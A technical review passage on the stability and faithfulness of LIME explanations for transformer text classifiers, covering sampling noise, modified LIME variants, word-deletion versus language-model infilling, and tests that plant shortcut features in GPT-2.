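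Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments are a better guide than the bound. The default of 5,000 texts kept the scores close to the predicted values, but with 50 texts they varied wildly. The bound is right that narrower kernels give noisier scores. At a fifth of the default width, the formula for the standard error gives about 2.85 times as much noise for errors of the same size, because few of the 5,000 texts keep much weight. The experiments also showed a wider spread at that width. Narrowing the kernel to make the explanation more local is therefore likely to require more texts.

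### Tests on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the stability of LIME on three transformers: BERT, its variant RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. They generated explanations with between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbed texts and compared each with the explanation from 5,000. The results cover three datasets of very different lengths:

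| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to the 5,000-text explanation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| symptoms to diagnosis | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The paper does not name the similarity measure beside these figures, but elsewhere it adopts rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists with most of the weight at the top. For each depth $k$, it takes the share of words that the two top-$k$ lists have in common and averages these shares with decreasing weights:

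$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

$A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ words of the two lists, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Burger and colleagues used 0.75 for IMDB, 0.49 for the diagnoses and 0.32 for gender bias in their main experiments. Swapping only the top two words lowers the overlap from 1 to $p$, which is 75% for IMDB. Swapping only the fifth and sixth words there lowers it by less than two percentage points.

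If the table uses the same settings, a typical IMDB comparison scores slightly lower than one with a single swap at the top of the ranking. The three rows also can't be compared directly, since one such swap would lower a gender-bias explanation's score to 32%. The gender-bias mean of 82% therefore implies that the top-ranked word usually kept its place.

These percentages reflect changes in the number of texts as well as in the random draw. The difference between a score from 1,000 texts and one from 5,000 is about 1.7 times as noisy as the difference between two independent runs of 5,000, so the smaller samples make the default of 5,000 look less stable than it is. Burger and colleagues criticize earlier work that used only 500 texts for the same reason. They found that explanations of short documents were quite stable with far fewer texts than the default, but on IMDB, small changes in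 the number of texts mattered when it was below 4,000.

A closer approach to a pure re-run is the baseline of their main experiment, in which neither the text nor the classifier changes:

| Dataset | Perturbed texts | Words compared | Share that stayed, across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender bias | 1,500 | top 2 | 87–93% |
| symptoms to diagnosis | 2,500 | top 3 | 76–88% |
| IMDB | 4,500 | top 5 | 82–83% |

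When LIME is re-run on a film review, an average of almost one of the top five words drops out. The order of the top words is less stable than the set itself. On IMDB, the average rank correlation among the top words was between about 0.5 and 0.66, with negative correlations counted as zero. Burger and colleagues used ELI5's version of LIME, so the exact figures may not hold for the standard package.

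Neither test recorded the signs of the scores. A word whose score went from +0.05 to −0.05 would keep its rank, since the ranking ignores the sign, and would be counted as stable. Overlap in a top-five list is therefore weak evidence that the words would keep their polarity labels.

### Two stability indices

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed measuring stability by running LIME several times under the same conditions and computing two indices that each range from 0 to 100.

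The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs choose the same features. It is the percentage of features that two explanations share, averaged over every pair of runs. Two ten-word lists with seven words in common score 70. The long "not good" review would score only about 27 at the default length, because the two words that matter always appear but the eight filler words rarely match. Asking for two words instead of ten would raise the index to about 100 without changing the classifier or the noise, so a low VSI can simply mean that the list is too long.

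The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how stable the scores themselves are across runs. Visani and colleagues derive each coefficient's variance from the regression and use it to build a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient. For each feature, they compute the share of interval pairs that overlap, then average these shares over the features.

Overlap is a weak test of agreement. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the scores differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, which sampling noise alone causes in about 0.6% of pairs. If the variance formula is right, the CSI is therefore close to 100 however noisy the scores are, because noisier scores have wider intervals. The CSI also can't detect sign changes near zero. With a standard error of 0.006, scores of +0.006 and −0.006 have overlapping intervals and count as agreement.

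Visani and colleagues tested the indices on credit applications from Italian financial institutions, using gradient-boosted decision trees with 20 features. Over ten runs, the indices distinguished a good choice of kernel width and ridge penalty from a bad one. They say the method extends to text as long as the surrogate is a ridge regression. They also warn that repeatable explanations can still match the model poorly, so a high index is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

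### S-LIME, BayLIME and GLIME

Three modified versions of LIME try to reduce the noise.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the data decide how many perturbed samples to draw. Their method selects features one at a time with the Lasso. At each step it compares the two strongest candidates and estimates the probability $p_n$ that their order would reverse in a new run. If the probability is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, it increases the sample from $n$ to

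$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

where $Z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. With a limit of 5% and an estimated 20% chance of reversal, the sample has to grow 3.8-fold. If two features are equally important, no finite sample separates them, so the user has to set a maximum.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on breast-cancer measurements, a synthetic function and hospital records for predicting sepsis. They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. For the top five features, the index rose from 0.26 with ordinary LIME to 1.0 with S-LIME for one sepsis patient, and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. But ordinary LIME used 1,000 samples and S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so much of the gain may come from more sampling.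 They did not test S-LIME on text, but the same idea could work with the stepwise selection that the text package uses for short explanations.

BayLIME adds outside information instead of more samples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, replaced the ridge regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from prior estimates of the scores and updates them with the classifier's outputs. With a single feature and equal sample weights $w$, the result is a weighted average:

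$$\text{score} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the samples, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ (a different $\alpha$ from S-LIME's) represent confidence in the prior and in the samples, respectively. The prior is the same in every run, so giving it more weight makes the result vary less. The prior might come from another explanation method or from explanations of similar inputs.

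Zhao and colleagues tested this on house prices, breast-cancer data and image classifiers. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME. The advantage of an informative prior also fades as the sample grows. With 5,000 perturbed versions of a long text, the prior would get only about 5% of the weight at a $\lambda/\alpha$ of 20, the weaker of the two main prior strengths they plotted. The steadier scores don't come from better knowledge of the classifier. A prior with the wrong sign for a word can produce that sign run after run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior may lead to explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad".

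Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced the instability of LIME on images to tiny sample weights. Their formula for the weights uses the number of masked image regions, where the text package uses the cosine distance. With 20 regions or words, the two give completely different results:

| Share missing | Weight in Tan and colleagues' image setting | Weight at text defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.995 |
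| 10 of 20 | $10^{-70}$ | 0.50 |

With weights like those in the middle column, almost all the samples have a negligible effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the scores towards zero. Tan and colleagues compared explanations from ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs. The Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.

This diagnosis doesn't apply to LIME's default settings for text. The weights of 5,000 perturbed texts add up to about 2,500, while the penalty is only 1, and in a long text the penalty shrinks the scores by only about 0.25%. Noise in text explanations comes mainly from the surrogate's poor fit.

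One version of GLIME draws samples near the original more often and then weights all samples equally. Its scores converge to the same values as LIME's, with fewer wasted samples. On images, 200 to 400 samples were enough for stable explanations. For a long text at the default width, the corresponding change would bring a modest gain, cutting the standard error by about 14%, as much as raising the number of sampled texts from 5,000 to 6,800.

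### Changes that more sampling cannot remove

Fixing the random seed makes LIME draw the same deletions every time, so the scores repeat exactly on the same software. This is useful for reproducing a published figure, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the scores. A score of +0.004 with a standard error of 0.006 is as uncertain as before, and a different seed or one extra word in the text would make LIME draw new deletions.

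Changing LIME's settings can change scores much more than changing the random seed does. In the earlier example, changing the kernel width changed the sign of the score for "good", and changing the length of an explanation changes every score in it. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of settings on synthetic data for which they knew the relevant features. For a point in one region of the data, LIME with its default neighbourhood picked out features that mattered for the model as a whole. When they made the neighbourhood ten times smaller for the same model and point, LIME found the three features that mattered locally.

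Burger and colleagues found that rewording a text without changing its meaning or predicted class can reorder the words in its LIME explanation more than re-running LIME on the same text does.

Retraining is the least studied of the four sources of variation. Fine-tuning a transformer twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different functions. They may agree on nearly every label but still respond differently to texts with half their words missing, which LIME relies on. Burger and colleagues explained three kinds of transformer but left open how much the model itself affects stability. Variation from retraining matters for broad claims such as "BERT relies on this word", but not for understanding what one deployed classifier does.

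### Estimating a score's standard error

The formula with $\sigma$ gives only a rough figure, but a standard error is easy to estimate from repeated runs. Run LIME $R$ times with different seeds and the same settings, and call a word's scores $b_1, \dots, b_R$. Their mean is $\bar b$ and their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(b_r - \bar b)^2}$$

This $s$ estimates the standard error of a single run. The mean of all the runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{R}$.

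Suppose ten runs on the long review give the word "good" these scores: −0.051, −0.038, −0.044, −0.047, −0.029, −0.052, −0.040, −0.046, −0.035 and −0.058. The mean is −0.044, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.0087, and the standard error of the mean is 0.0027. With ten runs, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from −0.050 to −0.038. The limit score is almost certainly negative at these settings.

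Each run should score every distinct word. If LIME returns only ten, some words will be missing from some runs. Averaging a word's score over only the runs that include it exaggerates the score, because LIME selected the word when noise made its score large. Replacing the missing scores with zeros is no better. The average should also use signed scores, with any absolute value taken afterward, because the absolute values of pure noise don't average to zero.

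How often the sign is wrong depends on how large the limit score is compared with the standard error of a single run:

| Limit score, in standard errors | Runs with the wrong sign | Pairs of runs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A positive or negative label looks equally definite in every row. In a text with 100 words, a few irrelevant ones will pass a two-standard-error test by chance, so a stricter threshold makes sense for anyone scanning the whole list.

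Ten runs take 50,000 classifier calls, or a little over four minutes at 200 texts a second. One run is also enough to estimate the standard error of a word's score, with no extra calls. One way is to split the run's 5,000 perturbed texts and their outputs at random into ten batches of 500 and fit the surrogate to each batch. The standard deviation of the word's ten scores, divided by $\sqrt{10}$, estimates the standard error for the full run. This works if the text has far fewer than 500 distinct words. For longer texts, it is safer to use the bootstrap, which draws 5,000 rows with replacement from the original 5,000, refits the surrogate, and repeats this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the word's scores across the refits then estimates the standard error.

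Training several classifiers with different seeds and running LIME $R$ times on each shows how much scores vary with retraining. The variance between the classifiers' mean scores includes sampling noise of $s^2/R$, and subtracting it leaves the variance due to retraining. If five classifiers give a word mean scores of 0.30, 0.22, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.25, the standard deviation between them is 0.067. With an $s$ of 0.01 and four runs each, sampling accounts for almost none of that, so more LIME runs would add little. Because LIME scores are linear in the classifier's probabilities, the average score of 0.26 estimates the word's score for an ensemble that averages the five classifiers' probabilities.

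## Does deleting words work as a probe of a transformer?

Deleting words works only partly as a probe of a transformer. It shows which words the classifier responds to, but the classifier was trained on complete sentences, and most of LIME's perturbed texts are not sentences. A score can therefore reflect the classifier's reaction to broken text as well as its use of the word. Replacing the deleted words with others that fit the context avoids the broken text but changes what the score measures.

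### What broken text does to BERT

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured the damage directly. They fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentiment (SST), on judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and on answering questions about a passage (MultiRC). They then altered the test texts and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost:

| Task | Accuracy on intact texts | Loss, one token deleted | Loss, one token replaced using BERT | Loss, LIME's perturbed texts |
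|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.8% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 16.4 |
| e-SNLI | 90.9% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| MultiRC | 69.1% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 17.9 |

BERT still works well with one token missing, so the measured effects of single deletions are fairly reliable. Results from LIME's texts are less reliable because many of them are missing several words, although LIME's kernel gives the most damaged texts less weight than this table does.

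Lower accuracy on texts with deleted words may come from missing evidence rather than broken text. A review that has lost "superb" may no longer show that it was positive. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained some BERT models normally and others with additional copies of the training texts that had 50% to 95% of their tokens removed. On test texts with tokens missing, the second group was up to 22.9 points more accurate with the same remaining words. Some of that gain may be better guessing, but it suggests that a normally trained BERT fails to use much of the evidence still in a damaged text.

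Hase and colleagues attribute the output on such texts to the random seed and the designer's choices rather than to training. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words and then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token, BERT's symbol for a hidden word. The score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask, but the classifier's training examples contain no masks. If the word gets 0.5 and the mask happens to get 0.3, the score is +0.2. With another seed the mask might get 0.7, and the score would be −0.2.

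Missing words can also push a classifier toward one class, an effect known as missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study it by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class before and after removing features. Their language tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, on medical exam questions.

Suppose the target probability falls in proportion to the share of words missing, whichever words they are, and falls by $a$ in total between the full text and the empty one. The share of words present is the number of ones in a row divided by $d$, so LIME's surrogate fits this decline exactly by adding $a/d$ to every word's score. With $a = 0.4$, each word in an eight-word review gains 0.05, including "the", while each word in a text of 100 distinct words gains only 0.004. This effect can therefore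 turn neutral words positive, mainly in short texts.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the skew without retraining the classifier. They multiply its logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing the matrix and constants so that predictions on inputs with missing words match those on intact inputs. Separate corrections for different fractions of missing words worked better than a single one. The method takes little compute and often reduced the skew more than retraining did. However, LIME then explains the corrected classifier, which is a slightly different function from the original.

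### What goes in the gap

A toy classifier shows how much the replacement matters. Let its log-odds for "positive" (the positive logit minus the negative one) be the plain average of one value per token, as if attention were spread evenly. In "The cast is superb", "superb" has the value 2 and the other words have 0, so the log-odds are 0.5. Removing one word changes them as follows, with a plus sign where removal lowers them:

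| What replaces the word | Effect of "superb" | Effect of "cast" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| a placeholder with value 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| a placeholder with value −1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| a fluent word ("decent", value 1; "crew", value 0) | +0.25 | 0 |

For the same classifier and sentence, "cast" has a negative effect when it is deleted, because its presence dilutes "superb". It has a positive effect when it is replaced with the second placeholder, because the classifier scores the placeholder itself as negative.

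Deletion, the LIME package's default, shortens the text and moves the later words to new positions. The package's placeholder string, "UNKWORDZ", is a poor choice for a transformer because the tokenizer is likely to split it into several fragments, so replacing half of a text's words with it can make the text longer. BERT's mask token does appear in pre-training, where it usually hides about 15% of the tokens, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include it. Many generative models have no mask token at all.

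Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked attention to their positions. Deleting the tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews. Setting their input vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token for BERT on the same task. The most fluent method, averaging the prediction over words that a language model suggests for the gap, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This is plausibly because a fluent word adds new evidence, which may be misleading, while a mask adds very little.

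These rankings may not carry over to newer models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, a generative model from Google. Erasing tokens, replacing them with mask or unknown-word tokens, and blocking attention all frequently produced inputs unlike those the model normally receives, while fluent edits did not.

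ferret, a Python library for explaining transformers, runs the LIME package with the model's own mask token. A comment in its code warns that masking and removing tokens give different results, and only masking is implemented. The code also lets LIME mask the special markers at the start and end of the input, then sets their scores to zero. BERT classifiers normally read the class off the start marker's position, so in roughly half the perturbed texts a mask sits where the classifier expects that marker.

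### All copies or one, words or fragments

The score of a repeated word depends on whether LIME removes all its copies together. The earlier classifier outputs 1 if "food" is present. In a long review that contains "food" twice, the word scores 1 if LIME removes both copies together. If LIME removes them separately, often one copy remains and keeps the output at 1, so each copy scores only about 0.37 at the default kernel width.

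Scoring each occurrence of a word separately helps with a transformer. A review may contain "good" in both "good cast" and "not good", and a joint score blends two uses that could have opposite signs. Separate scores require estimating more coefficients and, in the package, using the awkward placeholder.

Splitting words into subword tokens has the reverse effect on the total. If a classifier recognises a word only when all its fragments are present, the figures for required words from earlier apply to the fragments:

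| Fragments | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole word) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.29 |

Listing tokens singly therefore makes a rare word look weaker than it is, and adding up its fragments makes it look stronger. A fragment from the middle of the word may also be meaningless by itself, so its sign is hard to interpret. Removing whole words avoids both problems, but ferret has them because it treats every token as a separate feature. Lopardo and colleagues assume that words and tokens coincide and leave how the two interact to future work.

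### What a sum of word scores cannot represent

LIME's surrogate adds up one number per word. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer without information about word positions cannot be such a sum, except in trivial cases. The proof relies on attention weights adding up to 1, which makes attention an average. If the text is "perfect" repeated ten times, attention averages ten identical vectors, so the output is the same as for a single "perfect", whereas a sum would grow with each copy.

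Real transformers have position information, so Leemann and colleagues also ran experiments. They generated texts from ten words and drew the labels from log-odds that were the exact sum of the word weights. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and the generative model GPT-2 on these texts. As they repeated "perfect" more times in the test text, the true log-odds rose in a straight line. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while a simple fully connected network followed the line well.

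This hurts LIME less than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem covers texts of every length, while LIME only needs a sum that works for the perturbed copies of one text. In the averaging classifier above, replacing words with a placeholder keeps the number of tokens fixed, so each word contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds and a linear surrogate fits them exactly. Deleting words changes the denominator of the average, so the fit is no longer exact.

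As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM that gives each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$\text{log-odds} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten tokens and used each method to predict the change in output, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's, and LIME was among the less accurate methods. Part of the gain may come from the sampling, since they fitted this version of SLALOM to texts with a limited number of tokens removed, much like the test texts.

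SLALOM still can't represent negation. Its output for two words is a weighted average of its outputs for each word alone, so its score for "not good" must fall between its scores for "not" and "good". In the earlier example, "not good" scored lower than either word alone. Representing this requires a term for the pair, which neither surrogate has.

The surrogate's R² gives some warning of such interactions, but it is easy to misread because it compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the classifier's outputs:

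| Standard deviation of outputs | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The first row might be a review so one-sided that deletions hardly change the prediction. Its R² is poor, although the surrogate's errors are always small. The second row has a fairly good R², but its errors are ten times as large. R² also doesn't show which words interact, or whether the behaviour it summarises has anything to do with how the model treats intact sentences. A linear surrogate would perfectly fit the general negative response to gaps described above, which would raise R².

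### LIME on a single attention layer

The formula behind Lopardo and colleagues' result, mentioned earlier, shows how much the replacement token matters. Their network has $K$ attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms running side by side, and it averages their outputs. For head $i$, let $\alpha_{i,j}$ be the attention to word $j$, $v_{i,j}$ the word's value vector and $W_i$ the final linear layer. The subscript "unk" marks the same quantities for an unknown-word token in the word's place. Up to a constant factor, the limit score is approximately

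$$\beta_j \;\propto\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i\,\bigl(\alpha_{i,j}\,v_{i,j} - \alpha_{i,\text{unk}}\,v_{i,\text{unk}}\bigr)$$

Unlike an attention heat map, LIME can distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, because $W_i v_{i,j}$ can be negative and an attention weight can't. Suppose a single head gives "questionable" an attention of 0.10 and the final layer maps the word's value vector to −2, so the word contributes −0.20. If the unknown-word token would contribute −0.05 in its place, the word's LIME score is proportional to the difference, −0.15.

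The score also depends on the placeholder. If the unknown-word token contributed −0.30 instead, the score of "questionable" would be proportional to +0.10, even though the word itself had not changed. A word that contributes nothing gets a score proportional to minus the placeholder's contribution, and one that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a score near zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore call for care in choosing the placeholder.

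The theorem assumes a wide kernel, a long document in which no token repeats, and an input window much longer than the document. Its predictions held up reasonably well even when tokens were allowed to repeat. For a negative review of 99 tokens, five runs of LIME with default settings came close to the predicted scores. Over the whole test set, the Euclidean distance between the actual and predicted lists of scores averaged 0.81, which would be about 0.1 per word for a document with 70 distinct words. An error of that size is small compared with the strongest scores in the example, which exceeded 1 in absolute value, but it could flip the sign of weak ones.

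### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's rows of ones and zeros but uses a large language model to write one text for each row. The model must copy the retained words verbatim and replace the masked ones. The classifier then runs on the new texts, and a linear surrogate fits the outputs as usual.

Each explanation uses only 20 texts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes from a single prompt. Ten are "neutral" infills, meant to preserve the predicted class. The other ten are "boundary" infills, meant to push the text towards another class, and for these the prompt forbids replacing important masked words with synonyms. The method is more likely to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. It gives more weight to texts that are similar to the original, based on an average of word overlap and similarity of meaning.

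Mihaila and colleagues used 150 short texts that BERT had classified correctly, 50 from each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They compared the scores with the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5.

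| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

SHAP also removes parts of the text, but divides the credit using a rule from game theory. Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's internals. LIME-LLM outperforms standard LIME by 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA.

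Those percentages are much less impressive given that random scores would get 0.5. Standard LIME scored at that level on SST-2 and far below it on the other two datasets, so there it systematically ranked the marked words low. Noise from broken text should pull the result towards 0.5, so a reversed sign would better explain a score as low as 0.255. The package explains class 1 by default. In the usual coding of these datasets, class 1 is "acceptable" for CoLA, "normal" for HateXplain and "positive" for SST-2. If the comparison kept that default, LIME explained the wrong class for every CoLA and HateXplain text and for half of the SST-2 sentences, which were balanced between positive and negative.

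This is a guess based on the results, but it fits them closely. Reversing the sign of every score changes a ROC-AUC of x to 1 − x, so standard LIME would get 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM. Pham and colleagues also found clear agreement between standard LIME and human highlights on SST. People had marked about 48% of the words LIME selected, compared with 37% of all words.

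For their baseline, Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the text package's default is 25. On the package's scale, a width of 0.75 would give a 20-word sentence a weight of 0.003 with one word missing and almost zero with two missing.

LIME-LLM's results depend on which language model writes the infills. With GPT-4.1, ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Claude on HateXplain (0.659) and worse on CoLA (0.544). Integrated Gradients beat LIME-LLM on SST-2, and narrowly on HateXplain, when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms than ROC-AUC.

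Twenty texts are also very few for fitting the surrogate. SST sentences average about 20 tokens, so it has roughly as many coefficients as data points, and the penalty on large coefficients determines much of the result. The choice of masks and the infills also depend on which words the language model ranks as important. These are probably similar to the words human annotators choose, which would raise the agreement whether or not BERT uses them.

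### Free paraphrases, and no perturbation at all

LLiMe, which Fabrizio Angiulli and colleagues published in 2025, gives the language model more freedom by having it paraphrase the whole text, which can change vocabulary, word order and tone at once. For example, "The plot is dull but the cast is superb" might become "Great actors rescue a boring story", which keeps the praise and the complaint but none of the original words. A surrogate that records only which original words remain would learn that losing "superb" makes no difference.

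In the LIME-LLM comparison, LLiMe scored below 0.5 on all three datasets. It also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases. LIME-LLM at least keeps track of which words changed, through its rule of one infill per mask.

Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, train a small neural network to predict a word's score from two of BERT's internal vectors, one for the word and one for the whole text. Once trained, the network needs no further perturbed texts to explain a prediction. They report that this cuts the time by two orders of magnitude and the computation by four orders of magnitude.

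But the network is trained on LIME or SHAP scores for about 400 sentences per class. At LIME's default setting, that takes two million classifier runs per class before the network can produce its first quick explanation. The network learns to imitate LIME, including any part of the scores that comes from text broken by deleting words. Its reported agreement of about 92% with LIME and SHAP across four tasks therefore shows that it can imitate them, but not that deletion is a good probe.

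### Does an infilled word measure absence?

Deletion compares the text with and without the word, while infilling compares the word with whatever a language model puts in its place. These comparisons measure different things and can give very different results.

This is clearest with predictable words. Pham and colleagues examined a method that hides one word, lets BERT suggest replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probability. In the phrase "stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The original word therefore makes up 98% of the average, so its measured effect can't exceed 0.02 on the probability scale, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Replacing the classifier's last layer with random weights left the scores of such words near zero. BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time across the three datasets,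 so predictable words are common.

The same researchers modified LIME to fill each gap with BERT's top suggestion. The new scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrain the classifier without the top-ranked words, but agreed slightly less with human highlights. If BERT restores the original word, LIME still records it as deleted, which pulls the word's score towards zero.

LIME-LLM's boundary infills rule out synonyms for important words, but its neutral infills make them likely. In the toy review, deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.61. Replacing it with "excellent", which is equally strong, doesn't change the probability, while replacing it with an equally strong "awful" lowers it by 0.72. An even mix of the two replacements gives an average drop of 0.36. All four results describe the classifier correctly, but the average depends on a mix that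 the method's designers chose.

Boundary infills can also lead the surrogate to credit the wrong word. If asked to make the review negative while keeping "superb", a language model might change "the cast is superb" to "the cast isn't superb". The classifier's output drops, and the surrogate attributes the drop to the absence of "is", even though "is" contributes nothing to the original prediction. This error might average out over thousands of varied infills, but it may not over 20. Some boundary infills won't change the prediction. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that rewrites by large language models read naturally but often failed to change a BERT classifier's output.

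Infilling is the right way to test whether a milder word would have changed the prediction. Deletion and masking come closer to measuring the effect of a word's presence, even though they break the text. Running LIME with infilling and again with deletion or masking is a useful check on any score that matters. If the score changes sign by more than the sampling noise, the sign depends on what replaces the word.

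## How well do LIME explanations match what the classifier uses?

LIME is fairly good at finding the few words that a classifier depends on most. There is less evidence that it ranks the remaining words correctly. There is very little evidence on whether its signs are right for transformers, because most tests ignore the sign. Researchers call the match between an explanation and the classifier's behaviour faithfulness, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person.

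### The 2016 experiments

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so a company can use it on a rented model whose internals it can't see. Its scores are signed, unlike attention weights, and they can show that a classifier is making correct predictions for bad reasons.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied a newsgroup classifier that had 94% accuracy but relied on words such as "Posting". To see how this reliance affected its accuracy on other text, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and the classifier was right on only 57.3% of them. They then trained a second version on data from which they had removed many of the words that don't generalise. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that generalised less well.

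Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers and were good at picking the better one. They did better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes the most influential words one by one. In another experiment, workers with no background in machine learning marked words for deletion over three rounds. This took less than 11 minutes per classifier and greatly improved accuracy on the web pages. A third study used an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

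All these classifiers had an obvious flaw that showed up in the explanations, and people knew enough about religion or wolves to recognise it. The studies did not test whether a sensible-looking explanation makes people trust a classifier when LIME misses its flaw. None of the text classifiers was a transformer.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly, on models simple enough to show which words they used. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words in any one review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. The greedy method did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word at a time often didn't change the prediction. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but the test did not check their ranking or sign, and a transformer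 is far more complicated than these models.

### Planting a feature in a transformer

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-2 by planting actors' names in film reviews. In the training data, one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on positive test reviews was 84% with the original actor's name but only 54% with the name from the negative reviews, so the classifier was clearly using that name.

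They then took 1,000 positive reviews and compared the score of the planted name with the score of a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients of the output as the input moves from an empty baseline to the real text, and roughly as well as a new method the researchers built from GPT-2's attention heads. But LIME's scores for the two kinds of name were closer together than the new method's, so a user who had to guess a cut-off would probably make more mistakes with LIME.

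In a review that ended "Rating: 4/10", LIME gave the rating hardly any weight, while the new method ranked it highest. The low weight might be a failure of LIME, since ratings are a well-known shortcut in review data. It might also be accurate, because nobody planted the rating and its true effect in that review is unknown.

Planted features provide the closest thing to a known correct explanation for a transformer, but only for the planted word. Eshuijs and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2's internals suggests that certain attention heads respond to the planted name before the model has processed the whole review. A word that acts this independently is much easier for a linear surrogate to capture than negation. The researchers also took the absolute value of every score, so LIME would still count as successful if it gave the planted name the wrong sign.

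### Deleting the top words, or keeping only them

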